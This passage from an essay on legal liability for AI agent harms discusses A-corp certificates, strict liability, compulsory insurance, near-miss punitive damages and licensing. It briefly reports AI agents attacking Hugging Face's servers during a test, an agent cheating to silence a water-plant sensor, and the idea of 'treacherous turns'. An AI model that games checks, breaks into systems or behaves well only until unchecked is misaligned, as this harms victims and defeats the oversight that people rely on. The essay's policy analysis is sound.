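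The certificate would tie each action to a human owner, who could be held responsible for harm she could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to sort agents into coherent groups, which they call thick identity. An A-corp would own the computing power and money its agents need, so its managers would have good reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. An A-corp whose managers chose badly would lose resources to waste or theft and eventually go out of business. The surviving A-corps would respond to the threat of damages as well-run human companies do, because paying a victim would leave them less to spend on their other goals.

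The proposal is better suited to agents that trade openly than to those that hide, however. Without the certificate an A-corp has legally done nothing, which works for contracts and loans because the other side can refuse to deal. But an agent can break into a server without anyone legally recognizing its actions. An agent that wanted to attack a competitor could leave the certificate off, and investigators would again have to work out from logs who had sent it. If they succeeded, a court could still hold the A-corp liable, but the certificate would have contributed little.

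Arbel and colleagues also discuss "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well until it no longer needs to. A fine deters an A-corp only while the A-corp expects to keep needing money that courts can take. An agent that sells insurance may expect this, but an agent about to do something irreversible on a large scale might not expect any court to collect.

### Wild animals

Weil proposes strict liability as a way around the problem of proving fault. Courts already impose it for activities that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. He thinks developing the most advanced AI should be treated the same way. The Hugging Face case supports his view, because several precautions that didn't look obviously careless failed together. Under strict liability, neither side would need to argue about how a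 reasonable developer contains an agent, and the developer would have a reason to look for cheap precautions that no court had thought of.

Bills in Rhode Island and New York use the related principle that somebody should pay when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. The developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the act or was careless. The developer would therefore not be automatically liable if an engineer carelessly told the waterworks' agent to stay within the chemicals budget "whatever it takes". It would be automatically liable for the agent that cheated to silence a sensor, provided the water company had taken proper care.

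Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center prefer rules that vary with the kind of AI system. Harvard Magazine reports that their scheme borrows from medieval English law, under which people tolerated wild foxes, held owners responsible for dangerous dogs, and killed wolves. The researchers compare a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian, and its owner would correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. They compare a system that ranks patients in an emergency room to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed is like a fox because it has no clear owner.

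Open models are also a problem for strict liability. If the original developer had to pay for all the harm that others later did with an open model, hardly anyone would publish one, and the benefits would be lost along with the dangers. If the developer were not liable, the victim of a modified copy might have to sue someone with too little money to compensate them.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

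That is a small example of the *judgment-proof problem*. A defendant can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once the possible harm exceeds its assets.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs agents with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $50 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion a year. Even under perfect strict liability, the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $500 million a year, and it would be no higher if the disaster were a hundred times worse. A filter that halved the risk for $1 billion a year would cut the expected harm by $25 billion but the company's expected loss by only $250 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not use it.

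Even this calculation is too optimistic at Bostrom's threshold for devastation, because afterwards there may be no working court, no claimants and no bank to transfer the money. The prospect of a lawsuit also adds nothing to the managers' reasons for avoiding such an event. They already have strong personal reasons, since they would be exposed to it like everyone else.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for defendants who can't pay. Drivers, for example, must carry insurance, which compensates victims even if the driver has no savings and charges dangerous drivers higher premiums before they cause an accident. The October panel discussed a version for AI based on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear operators to buy private insurance and contribute jointly to the costs of a larger accident, up to a limit. Weil wants to require developers to carry insurance from when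 they start using a model internally, or even earlier in its development, because most AI rules apply only after release and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test.

The greatest benefit of insurance may be that an insurer would have to inspect the company to set a price. It could charge more for a test with the filters off, and refuse cover if nobody was watching the logs. But the amount that the company and its insurer could pay would still be too small. In the example, the company would gain from buying the $1 billion filter only if the two could together pay out $2 trillion. Insurers also depend on claims arriving separately, so that many customers' premiums cover a few customers' losses. If agents at a thousand companies share a flawed model, all thousand may claim in the same week. Weil accepts that some risks are too large or too correlated to insure.

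For disasters too large to insure, Weil proposes making companies pay for near misses. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Weil would have courts award them after a small accident whose damage the company can pay for, in proportion to the uninsurable disaster that the same conduct could have caused. In the example, if the company's agents cause one minor breach a year on average, punitive damages of $50 billion per breach would make it pay the full expected harm. A filter that halved both the breaches and the risk of disaster would then save the company $25 billion a year, so it would install one at once. Weil thinks courts should consider such awards in cases like Hugging Face, although he grants that the risk there may have been small, since the agents seem to have been trying only to pass their test.

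The example assumes a probability of disaster, but a real court would have to estimate it. One expert might say one in a thousand and another one in a billion, which would change the award by a factor of a million. American law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If a breach cost $5 million to clean up, an award of $50 billion would be ten thousand times that. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and nearly everyone a catastrophe would harm is outside it.

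The method also works only if near misses are common and visible. If the company's agents had a minor breach only once in ten years, the award would have to be $500 billion, everything the company owns. With a pathogen, there might be no near miss at all. A company that expects to pay billions for each near miss also has a strong motive to hide them, and much of what is publicly known about dangerous agents comes from companies that reported their own. Weil's proposal would therefore need compulsory reporting, with harsher penalties for failing to report an accident than for the accident itself. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting together with liability rules.

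The remaining option is to control the activity before any harm occurs. Governments license nuclear power stations and new medicines because compensation is a poor substitute for preventing deaths. A licence for an AI developer could require isolation, monitoring and an outside inspection before it ran its most capable agents. A regulator could withdraw the licence after a near miss without having to put a monetary value on a global catastrophe. Florida's lawsuit seeks something similar, a court order forbidding OpenAI to develop new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office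 of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Licensing has its own weaknesses. Inspectors know less about a new model than its developer does, and the developer may know little. A regulator that is too strict delays useful medicines and software, and one that is too lenient gives a dangerous company a licence it can cite in court. Licensing also has no effect on people who have already downloaded a model, or on developers in countries that don't require a licence. Unlike damages, though, it doesn't depend on anyone being left to pay.
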